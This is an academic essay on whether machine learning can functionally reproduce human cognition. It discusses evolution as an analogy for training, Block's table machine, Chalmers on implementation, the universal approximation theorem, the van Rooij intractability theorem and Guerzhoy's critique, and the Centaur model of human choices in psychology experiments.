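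In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways of talking about agency in biology. Asking what a bird gains by singing treats the bird as an agent whose traits serve a purpose, while saying that Mother Nature chose the song treats natural selection itself as the agent. Okasha defends treating organisms as agents when their traits work together towards a single end, but is much more sceptical about Mother Nature. The distinction is useful here because the comparison with machine learning tends to conflate the two. A bird may have several objectives even if natural selection has none, and formal measures of goal-directedness can be applied to the bird without assuming anything about selection.

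### Why animals don't aim at fitness

Alexander cites the biologists' slogan that organisms are "adaptation-executors, not fitness maximizers". They carry out behaviours that helped their ancestors reproduce, usually without representing reproduction as a goal.

One reason is timing, since an animal can't learn to survive from a signal that arrives when it dies, or to find a mate from a signal that arrives after a lifetime of failing to. The essay in Asterisk explains that evolution instead produced rewards for things that tend to come earlier, such as food, warmth, play and company. These rewards differ between species according to what each has to learn. For example, beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks, and young squirrels pay attention to acorns.

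Another reason is that an animal can't observe its fitness, such as how common its genes will be in a thousand years. Selection could only favour responses to things that an animal can detect and that were correlated with reproduction in the past, such as the taste of sugar. The responses continue when the correlation breaks, so people enjoy artificially sweetened drinks even though these contain almost none of the energy that sweetness once signalled.

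Songbirds show how much an immediate objective can differ from the evolutionary reason for it. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond according to how close each note comes to the memorised one, so the bird's brain rewards matching the tutor. When the bird sings to a possible mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals and it performs the song as learned. Singing well helps the bird breed, but it doesn't learn from how many offspring it has.

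Innate rewards must also apply to things that the genome can't describe. Someone who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, yet no gene could contain the concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes that parts of the learning subsystem gradually learn to predict innate reactions, which connects these reactions to concepts the person has learned. If this is right, what people come to care about depends on their experience as well as their genes, which further removes it from fitness. This mechanism is speculative, but some mechanism must exist, because people do feel shame about such things.

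People are unusual in that they could adopt fitness as an explicit aim. Someone who understands genetics could decide to spread as many copies of their genes as possible, but hardly anyone tries, even though sperm banks would make this fairly easy for a man.

### What a shared kind of origin implies

Natural selection produced moss as well as human brains, so even if training were exactly like selection, it would not follow that training produces anything like human thought. The outcome depends on which behaviours bring success, what the process has to work with and how long it runs. Premise 2 therefore gives premise 3 very little support. Evidence about the particular abilities that training has produced does support the idea that networks could do what brains do, and it would be equally good evidence if brains had come about in some other way.

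Natural selection produced brains without anyone understanding how they work, and training can likewise produce abilities that engineers don't understand. Anthropic's researchers, for example, had to investigate how their own model predicts the end of a line. The comparison therefore rules out one argument against machine minds, that nobody can build what nobody understands.

The comparison also undermines any direct inference from what a process rewarded to what its product pursues. What else it reveals depends on what training is compared to. If training corresponds to evolution, people who use contraception are a striking precedent, since they understand what selection favoured and act against it. If training corresponds to a lifetime of learning, as Pope and Byrnes think, the relevant precedent is how people treat the things that their own brains reward. This precedent is more mixed,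 because people spend much of their lives seeking food, comfort and approval, but may also refuse to try an addictive drug because they know how rewarding it would be.

There is reason to expect networks to fit their rewards more closely than animals fit theirs, because training can adjust every weight in response to the reward many thousands of times, whereas selection affects behaviour only through a small genome and once per generation. A closer fit in training could still come from habits that fail elsewhere, such as GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to useless keys. Developers can change a network's reward, retrain it and see what it does in new situations. Nobody can rerun the evolution of a primate, so such experiments are better evidence about what networks pursue than anything in the history of animals.

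## What it would mean to reproduce human cognition functionally

Someone could reject premise 2 completely and still accept the argument's conclusion that machine learning can functionally reproduce human cognition. The strength of that conclusion depends on what counts as reproducing a function.

### Three grades of reproduction

The least demanding standard is that a machine behaves as a person would in the cases tested. A stricter standard is that it computes the same input-output function, so that for every possible sequence of inputs it gives each response with the same probability as the person would. The strictest standard adds that the machine must have the same internal causal organisation, so that its parts affect one another as the corresponding parts of the person do.

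A program can pass tests without computing the same function as a person. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an early chatbot by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. It looked for keywords in what the user typed. If it found "father", for example, it might ask what else came to mind when the user thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The program was convincing in short conversations, but anyone who tested its limits soon found them.

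Two machines can also compute the same function in different ways. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, imagines one machine that outputs zero for every number it receives, and another that does a long calculation to determine whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. Only the second does any arithmetic, but no one could tell them apart from their outputs alone.

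Both stricter standards need more detail before anyone can apply them to people. No two people respond identically to everything, so a machine would have to match the function of one particular person or some plausible person. Causal organisation depends on the level of description. A machine could match a brain neuron by neuron but not molecule by molecule, or match only larger units such as memories and plans. Chalmers expects that a brain carries out many computations at once, which differ in the parts of the brain they cover and in their level of detail. Anyone claiming to have reproduced a brain's organisation therefore has to specify the level.

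### Block's table machine

Block's main example is a machine that would respond sensibly throughout a conversation without thinking about any of its replies. The conversation is typed and limited to an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers lists every one in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and outputs its second sentence. After the user's next sentence, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with all three sentences and outputs the fourth.

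This machine would have a sensible reply to anything the user might type, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know the method, the quality of the chess is no evidence that this person understands the game. Block thinks a machine designed by people would have intelligence of its own if it had general abilities to learn and solve problems.

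If there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, a list of all possible 100-sentence conversations would have 10^1500 entries. Storing just one reply to each thing the user might say would reduce this to about 10^750, still far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute the idea that intelligence *is* the capacity to respond sensibly. A defender of that idea could exclude machines whose storage or search grows explosively, but this adds a condition on how the machine works inside, which concedes Block's point that intelligence depends on internal processing.

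*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, disqualifies it. For example, the machine couldn't discuss the morning's news. Block considers this case and points out that an intelligent castaway couldn't either.

The size of the list matters more for judging a real machine than for Block's argument. The weights of Llama 3 70B take up about a trillion bits, which is too few to store a table of replies to everything a user might type. If a system of that size responds sensibly across an open-ended range of conversations, it must use a more compact procedure, though not necessarily one that resembles a person's. Block suggests that a smaller set of stored conversations, together with tricks like Weizenbaum's, might do as well as most people, since people misread sentences and get bored.

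### Whether a rock runs every program

Block's machine shows that the right behaviour doesn't guarantee the right organisation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the opposite worry, that the right organisation is too easy to have. He argued that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite-state automaton (a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them).

An observer can match a rock to an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Radiation keeps altering the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the observer can label all the states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and those in the other three minutes "B". Under these labels, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton would. By grouping the rock's states differently, the observer could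 match it to any other automaton, including one that supposedly describes a mind.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, suggests that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. Anything counts as a computer if an observer can assign zeros and ones to its states, whereas a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, so nobody can make one out of pigeons. Searle concludes that nobody could discover that the brain is a computer the way people discovered that the heart is a pump.

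Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock matches only what the automaton did on one occasion. A real implementation must also follow the automaton's rules under other conditions. Whenever it is in a state that counts as A, however it got there, it must move to one that counts as B. If a cloud had passed over the rock at 12:03, its later states would have been different, and nothing in Putnam's grouping makes those states count as B. The automaton may also have rules for states that never came up in those seven minutes, and the grouping doesn't cover them. Similarly, a video of someone's life shows the same events, but it wouldn't react if a viewer interrupted it.

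This requirement is not enough by itself. Suppose the machine that always outputs zero also keeps a list of every number it has received. Each history of inputs then leaves it in a different physical state, and an observer can pair that state with the one the prime-tester would have reached after the same inputs. If a dial supplies any remaining states, the machine meets the requirement under every condition, although it still does no arithmetic.

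Chalmers's solution is to require that the state have separate parts. A prime-tester might hold the number in one part and the divisor it is trying in another. An implementation needs a distinct physical region for each part, and it must move to the correct next state for every combination of their contents. A system that met this requirement using only stored records would need every part to record the contents of all the parts at each step. With three parts, it would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that such a system is logically possible and that the definition needs more work to exclude it, but no rock or wall comes close to qualifying.

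An observer can still choose which computation to look for, and even a rock has the organisation of a trivial machine with one state. But once the observer has chosen a complicated computation, whether the wall performs it is a fact about the wall. The strictest standard therefore has content that the bare latent-state description lacks, and researchers can test it much as they test a latent state's causal role.

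Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, makes the weaker claim that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the steps a program takes on one particular input. Bishop thinks this shows that feelings can't be functional states. The argument has some force if what a person feels in a given minute depends only on what happens in that minute. But it isn't an objection to reproducing cognition functionally, because what a system can do includes how it would respond to inputs it never receives.

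### Why multiple realisability cuts both ways

Different materials and mechanisms can do the same job, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025), in *Modern Alchemy*, give the example of IBM's System/360, a family of computers from the mid-1960s. RCA sold a rival that used the same instructions but was, according to its brochure, "quite different" internally. The Soviet Union and its allies built their own version, including a model that combined several time-saving features no single IBM model had. IBM's programs ran on these machines because the engineers had copied what the instructions did, rather than the circuits.

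This supports the hope of reproducing cognition in silicon, but it makes it harder to infer how the brain works from a network's success. Guest and colleagues compare computers with porcelain, which Europeans took centuries to copy from China. If a new ceramic matches porcelain in colour, hardness and translucency, each match is further evidence that it is porcelain. But two computers that run all the same programs may have no matching parts, and a near-perfect copy of a computer may run nothing if one connection is broken. Correlations between a network's activity and a brain's are therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Guest and colleagues complain that cognitive scientists treat the mind as a computer or as a substance like porcelain, depending on which suits their argument.

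The complaint is fair when the only evidence is that outputs or overall activity match. More detailed comparisons can provide stronger evidence. For example, one of the models that learned to predict the virtual corridor also separated its states in the same order as the mice did, which is some evidence that its mechanism resembles theirs.

Multiple realisability is also relevant to premise 3, the inference from shared form to shared function. The inference holds if "form" means the whole causal organisation, but premise 1 establishes much less than that. A defender would do better to argue that function doesn't depend on form.

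### The functionalist case

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, whether or not neurons are involved. Pain, for example, is whatever state is typically caused by injury and makes whoever has it cry out and want it to stop.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2025), a Google researcher, traces the idea to Alan Turing's 1936 work. Turing described a universal machine that can compute anything another computing machine can, given a description of that machine. It could be built from gears or silicon chips, or it could be a person with a pencil. Agüera y Arcas concludes that if intelligence is a function in this sense, an imitation of intelligence is real intelligence.

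He argues that living things already work this way. Human cells make ATP, the molecule that carries their energy, by one process that uses oxygen and another that doesn't, and they can use ATP from either. A cochlear implant does the work of an inner ear to the extent that it turns sounds into the right nerve signals.

Turing's machine and the chatbot are both good examples, but they meet different standards of imitation. The universal machine matches the machine it imitates on every input, while a conversation tests only a tiny sample of what a chatbot might do. A convincing conversation is therefore only evidence that the chatbot computes the same function as the person it imitates, and the strength of that evidence depends on how varied the tests are.

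Another argument starts from the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer could calculate any process that can physically occur. If so, a computer with enough memory and time could work out what a given brain would do in response to any input. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues reject the thesis in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), partly because physical processes don't generally seem to happen in discrete steps and are rarely as deterministic as algorithms. But functionalists need only a close approximation, and a program can use random numbers. Block suggests imagining a surface over the sense organs that rounds off every stimulus. If the rounding is fine enough, it makes no difference to the person's experience or behaviour. Even Searle thinks a computer could obviously simulate a brain, in the sense that it can simulate the weather.

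A program that simulated every neuron might even have the brain's causal organisation at that level. But engineers would write it from a complete description of a brain, without machine learning. The argument from physics therefore supports the possibility of artificial cognition in general, but a defender of step 4 still has to show that a neural network could compute the right function and that training could find that network.

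### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

The universal approximation theorem answers the first of these needs. Its simplest version concerns a network with one layer of N units between input and output:

g(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the input, wᵢ holds unit i's weights, bᵢ is a constant, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and vᵢ determines how much the unit contributes to the output. Now take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error ε, however small. With enough units, some choice of weights will give

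|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the range

Antikythera's *Learning*, a chapter of Agüera y Arcas's book, explains that extra layers would add nothing without the function σ, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. A common σ outputs zero if the total is negative and otherwise outputs the total itself, so each unit can put one bend in a graph. Ten units can approximate the curve x² between 0 and 1 with ten straight segments that are never off by more than 0.0025, and a hundred units reduce the largest error to 0.000025.

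In Antikythera's *Ourselves*, Agüera y Arcas uses the theorem to answer the neuroscientists' objection about spikes and complexity, since a larger network of simple units could approximate a network of complicated, spiking ones. He answers the objection about depth by arguing that a network with feedback can do the work of a hundred layers in a hundred time steps, and can act on a rough early guess if it must react quickly, as when a tiger appears. He accepts that the cortex, which is full of feedback, is not wired like the purely feedforward networks engineers have used to recognise images, but he claims that such differences needn't affect what a network can do.

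The theorem doesn't limit how many units this takes. If a function has 100 inputs and an engineer divides the range of each into ten steps, there are 10^100 combinations to cover. Some functions are regular enough to need far fewer units, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that human cognition is one of them.

It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. Suppose a network has to learn x² from 11 examples, at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

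x² + sin(10πx)

has exactly the same values at all 11 points, but between them it differs from x² by as much as 1. A good network exists for each function, and the examples fit both equally well. Which of them training approaches depends on the design of the network and the training method. Even when the examples leave no doubt about the function, training by small steps can get stuck at weights that no small change would improve.

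For the same reason, the theorem doesn't address causal organisation. If conversations are encoded as numbers, some network also approximates Block's table. Guest and Martin (2025), in *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?*, count misapplying the theorem as a mark of "naive computationalism", which treats cognition as computation but ignores what computer science implies about it. The theorem does refute the objection that networks of simple units are the wrong kind of thing to compute what brains compute. It doesn't establish whether anyone could find the right network with a feasible amount of data and computing power.

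### Whether deciding what matters is a computation

Jaeger and colleagues think that no algorithm could fully do what an organism does, because an organism's most basic cognitive task isn't a computation. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to determine what is relevant. For the pedestrian at the kerb, the car's speed matters and the colour of the driver's hat doesn't. But the list of things that might matter is endless and could include ice, a ball rolling into the road, or a driver looking down at a phone. These things share no property that a general rule could pick out. Jaeger and colleagues call this a "large world", and contrast it with the "small world" of an algorithm, where every problem is already well defined.

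Jaeger and colleagues argue that rules of thumb don't solve the problem of picking out what is relevant. Each rule suits certain kinds of situation, so the agent must first recognise which kind it is in, and to do that it must already pick out the relevant features. A systematic search for the best features would need limits, and finding those limits would take another search, and so on without end. Since organisms do cope, Jaeger and colleagues infer that organisms don't rely on computation alone. In their view, relevance depends on goals, and having goals depends on being alive. A cell has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so some things are good or bad for it, whereas a machine has only the purposes that others give it.

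A functionalist can answer that the regress has to stop somewhere in an organism too, and that evolution can supply the stopping point. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes evolved values as "relevance filters". A foul taste amounts to a prediction that the food will make the animal ill, and the animal can stop eating without considering everything else the food might do. Training could plausibly give a network similar filters. Those filters would come from outside the network, but an animal doesn't choose its innate tastes either. The remaining difference is that an animal's filters help keep that animal alive.

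The idea that algorithms only work with categories supplied in advance also fits trained networks poorly, since nobody programmed the Texas features into Claude. Jaeger and colleagues maintain that the programmer still supplies the frame, but indirectly. This is true of the tokens a language model receives, but in the same sense a person's retina supplies a fixed frame for everything they see.

Jaeger and colleagues allow that an algorithm can mimic how organisms decide what is relevant, though never completely. If Block is right that an intelligent being's senses might distinguish only finitely many inputs, then only finitely many sequences of input fit into a lifetime, and a large enough table could hold the right response to each. Looking up a response in a table is an algorithm, so what algorithms miss can't be behaviour over a finite life. The table is a problem for anyone who defines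 intelligence by behaviour, but here it supports the functionalist. The argument from relevance is more plausible as a claim about how organisms produce their behaviour, which bears on causal organisation.

### Whether cognition requires life

Enactive theories typically emphasize self-maintenance, and they treat cognition as something a living body does in dealing with its surroundings. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that language models easily count as agents if agency consists of representing and computing, but that this is very doubtful under enactive and related theories.

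Agüera y Arcas replies that life is itself computational. In the 1940s, before anyone knew the structure of DNA, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out that a self-reproducing organism needs coded instructions for building itself and machinery that reads and follows them. DNA and ribosomes turned out to play these roles. Von Neumann also saw that the machinery amounts to a universal computer made of the same stuff it manipulates. If that is right, self-maintenance is one more function a machine could have. Agüera y Arcas adds that a cochlear implant's inability to reproduce by itself proves little, since a kidney can't either and both depend on a larger system.

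This last point stretches "life" to cover all useful technology, whereas enactive theorists care about whether a system keeps itself in existence. A cochlear implant does nothing to maintain itself, and neither does a file of network weights. The reply is more persuasive about machines that nobody has built yet, which might have to find energy and repair themselves to keep running.

### Function and consciousness

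The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that life matters to consciousness in particular. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on the present course of development, but more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Someone could accept this and still expect machines to match everything people do.

Agüera y Arcas quotes Searle's famous remark that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to leave us all wet. Functionalists usually answer that it depends on what the computer simulates, since simulated rain isn't wet but simulated addition does give the sum. Planning a route seems more like addition than like rain, but the two sides disagree about whether pain is also like addition.

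Agüera y Arcas argues that consciousness evolved because it affects behaviour. If an animal reliably picks fruit out of a forest, it must recognise fruit, and nobody worries about "fruit zombies" that pick it without recognising it. He thinks that self-consciousness is similarly the ability to model oneself and others. But recognising fruit is an ability by definition, and the comparison assumes that consciousness is one too.

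Even if a system matched the brain's causal organisation, there would be room for doubt about whether it had a mind. Block describes a robot that looks and acts like a person and has internal states with the same causal roles, but in which a crowd of tiny people does the work. *The China Brain* presents such robots as evidence that functionalism is too liberal, meaning that it attributes minds to systems that have none. Many functionalists accept this consequence and, according to Block, tend to say that discovering a best friend was built this way would be no reason to think the friend mindless. Chalmers, whose definition of implementation functionalists rely on, considers it "not implausible", but also not obvious, that minds arise from causal organisation.

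The dispute extends to moral standing if that depends on being able to suffer. A functionalist would have to give a complete functional copy of a person the same consideration as the original, while someone who thinks feeling requires a living body might give it none. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* raises ethical questions both about AI that is conscious and about AI that only seems to be, and warns against selling "our minds too cheaply" to machines. If the copy were perfect, no behavioural test could show which kind it was, because both sides would expect the same behaviour from it.

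## Whether learning from data can reproduce human cognition

Even if some neural network could do everything a human mind does, developers would still have to find it by training. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that training cannot find one in a realistic amount of time. Other researchers have trained a network on human behaviour and measured how closely it matches that behaviour.

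### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that some program behaves as people do. Their theorem is about a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to find such a program by machine learning. Ingenia can collect any number of examples. Each example pairs a situation s, described by a string of at most n zeros and ones, with something a person might do in it. The finished program must fit in a fixed amount of memory.

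Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of those that people might display in situation s. Ingenia's program A is good enough if

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of picking a behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny and can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For example, if two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 25% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², Ingenia's program would need to succeed 25.01% of the time. The learning method needs only a small chance of finding such a program.

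Ingenia also has advantages no real engineer has. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant details, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is too hard under these conditions, it must be at least as hard in practice.

"Too hard" here means intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

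The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples of strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program below a certain size gets every label right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to work out which. This sounds easy, but van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that it is intractable. They then argue by contradiction:

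1. Assume that a tractable method for Ingenia's problem exists.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, the learning method should find one that at least beats chance. If no program can beat chance, the method can't find one. These steps would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance tractably, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the method in step 1 can't exist. (Like most results of this kind, the proof depends on the unproven but widely believed assumption that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.)

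Van Rooij and colleagues infer that every AI system built so far must have failed to solve Ingenia's problem, because its training finished. They call such systems "decoys", which seem human-like in undemanding tests but behave differently from people in an enormous number of other situations. They think the same is true of models of language, reasoning or perception alone, since people can use each of these in an unlimited range of situations. They argue that building the parts separately wouldn't help, because anyone who could tractably build and combine them would have a tractable way to build the whole.

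### Whether the theorem is about people

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that nothing in the proof is specific to human behaviour. Every step would stay the same if "human behaviour" were replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it more than a decade ago. The proof would also apply to sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is very easy to learn.

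Guerzhoy traces the problem to the samples the learning method receives. In step 1, the method only has to work on human behaviour, but in step 2 it receives samples from any source that a fast program could imitate. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on some of these other sources, such as a cryptographic function designed to have no discoverable pattern. Human behaviour, by contrast, has much structure. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people rarely produce random strings of letters.

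If Ingenia's method has to learn from every such source, the proof works but shows only that no tractable method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to concluding that a particular logic puzzle is hard because some puzzles of its type are. The advantages that van Rooij and colleagues gave Ingenia don't fix the argument, because they may have made the problem easier in some ways but harder in another.

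Guerzhoy thinks any proof of this kind would face three barriers. One is that a mathematical proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of that behaviour, or at least of the features that make it hard to learn, and nobody has such a definition.

Anyone who tries to avoid this by focusing on an especially hard part of human behaviour faces another obstacle. People can, for instance, follow an algorithm to encrypt a message by hand. But human working memory is small, so they would probably write down the intermediate steps, and the result would be easier to predict from data that included those steps. If the data left out both the steps and the secret key, nobody could learn to predict the result, but this would reveal little about human cognition. The training data may also already include code for most of the complicated algorithms people follow.

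The last barrier is that every learning method favours some patterns over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. Networks that apply the same small filter across a whole image learn to recognise objects unusually well, because objects look similar wherever they appear. A proof would have to show that no feasible method has a bias that suits human behaviour. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find such a bias, but says nobody has proved this.

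Children seem to succeed at this kind of learning, since they learn to talk like the people around them from a few years of experience. A defender of the theorem could reply that evolution gave children a suitable bias. If so, the right bias makes the problem manageable, and the question is whether engineers can find one too.

The low bar that van Rooij and colleagues set is also a problem for their argument. If their theorem applied to human behaviour at the lengths that matter in practice, a trained system shouldn't be able to choose human-like behaviour even slightly more often than chance, yet language models continue long passages of text in human-like ways far more often than that. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that the theorem describes how the difficulty grows with length, so success at any particular length doesn't refute it. But this also means the theorem can't establish the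 length at which the difficulty becomes overwhelming, and the situations people face in a lifetime have a limited length. The theorem therefore gives little support to a forecast about the next few decades.

### How both sides restated their claims in 2026

Van Rooij's closest thing to an answer seems to be that the samples in the proof are not completely arbitrary, because a fast process must be able to generate them. Guerzhoy discusses this point and replies that it still allows cryptographic functions and many other sources that are nothing like people.

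van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, repeat the theorem without replying to this objection. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI by machine learning, and that existing systems can't realistically have people's general abilities. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij puts it more strongly, saying that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained" to reach human-level cognition and won't even get close. The theorem would not support "never" even if Guerzhoy were wrong about it, because people can still solve an intractable problem in cases that happen to be small or easy.

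*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) credits van Rooij and colleagues with making their argument precise enough for others to find the flaw. Guerzhoy also finds that many less formal arguments against language models are really about what the models can learn. For example, some critics say language models lack world models. Since a large enough network could represent a world model, this amounts to a claim that training on text won't produce one, which researchers can investigate by experiment.

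Guerzhoy adds an argument from physics. Purely physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If no physical process could do this tractably, then either the usual assumptions about hard problems are false or something extraordinarily unlikely happened here. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that producing human-level intelligence is intractable by any method. It has less force against van Rooij and colleagues, whose problem is to match existing people by studying samples of their behaviour, which evolution did not have to do.

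The theorem therefore does not settle whether learning from data can reproduce human cognition. A defender of step 4 still needs a learning method whose biases suit human behaviour, and evidence that the method works on cases outside its training data.

### Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They turned 160 experiments into text, including the instructions and every choice each participant made. The dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, kept its weights fixed, and trained only a set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The loss counted only the model's predictions of people's choices.

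They used 90% of the participants for training and tested the model on the rest. Centaur's average loss on these new participants was 0.44. A loss is easier to interpret as a probability:

typical probability = exp(−average loss)

Centaur therefore assigned a typical probability of about 64% to people's choices, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had one.

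The researchers also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. One was a variation on the "two-step task", in which a participant chooses one of two spaceships to look for treasure. Each spaceship usually flies to one particular planet but occasionally goes to the other. If a participant finds treasure after an unusual flight, someone acting on simple habit would choose the same spaceship again, while someone who plans ahead would switch to the one that usually goes to that planet. The new version kept this structure but replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another experiment added a third option to a gambling task that Centaur had seen with two. A third tested logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

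| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Gambling task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

The figures are the typical probabilities that each model gave to people's actual responses. Training on human choices helped in every case, which is good evidence that Centaur learned something more general than the details of particular experiments. The comparison with the specialised model in the gambling task is less impressive, because that model had been fitted to the two-option version and did little better with three options than guessing, which would give 33%. Centaur predicted logical reasoning better than Llama did, but still poorly.

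Centaur also helped to predict how long people took to respond. People tend to respond more slowly when they are less certain what to choose. A statistical model based on the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the specialised models. All three figures include variation explained by fitting differences between some groups of responses separately, so the differences between the figures are more informative than the figures themselves.

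### Predicting the next choice and behaving like a person

In the tests of choices, Centaur was given the participant's earlier choices when it predicted the next one, which makes prediction much easier. Suppose people in an experiment repeat their previous choice 80% of the time. A program using only this fact would give their choices a typical probability of 61%, without any information about why they repeat themselves.

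In a harder test, Binz and colleagues had Centaur take part in experiments alone, so that it had to build on its own earlier choices. In a gambling task with two options, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In the two-step task, repeated runs produced a mixture of habit and planning similar to the one among people. To check that Centaur did not simply predict everything well, Binz and colleagues also tested it on economic games, where it predicted people's choices with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%.

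Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, agree that Centaur predicts people's behaviour well but report that the behaviour it generates on its own differs systematically from theirs. They conclude that it isn't yet a reliable substitute for human participants. Centaur therefore does not match people's behaviour even in tested cases, if those cases include whole sessions and not only the next choice.

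Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist who has often criticised neural networks as models of the mind, makes the related complaint that researchers haven't tested Centaur in the right way and that its predictions come from processes unrelated to human performance (Bowers, 2025). The example of repeated choices shows how this could happen. A model can exploit a statistical regularity in the data, called a shortcut, and score as well as a model that captures the reason for the regularity.

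Researchers can find shortcuts by designing tests in which a model that uses one would give different answers from a person. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes how Bowers and colleagues apply this idea to vision. A network might recognise elephants mainly by the texture of their skin. Ordinary photographs would never reveal this, because the elephants in them have elephant skin, but a picture of a cat covered in elephant skin would. Networks recognise objects about as accurately as people, and many researchers infer that they do it in a similar way. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is weak evidence for this, because a network that relied on texture would probably have been just as accurate.

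Some vision researchers reply that the alternatives to neural networks explain much narrower sets of results, and that it is odd to reject networks for not explaining everything and prefer models that cover less. Bowers and colleagues answer that they don't want to abandon networks, but want researchers to stop emphasising successful predictions while playing down failures.

### Whether Centaur is a model of cognition

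*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. The paper also objects that Centaur could model almost any behavioural data, including data that didn't come from people. Centaur's failure to predict the artificial player partly answers this objection. It suggests that the trained model is specific to people, at least in those games. It doesn't show that the method is, since researchers could presumably have trained the model on artificial players instead.

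Van Rooij and Guest compare such models to tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before anyone could explain the tides by the moon's gravity. *Centaur: A model without a theory* calls Psych-101 a valuable resource but denies that Centaur is a theory.

Binz and colleagues partly agree, since they describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step. They also give an example of how a model that does not explain behavior can help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, who differed in reliability, had rated each product positively. The researchers prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe the participants' strategy. In its description, people counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert's rating to break ties.

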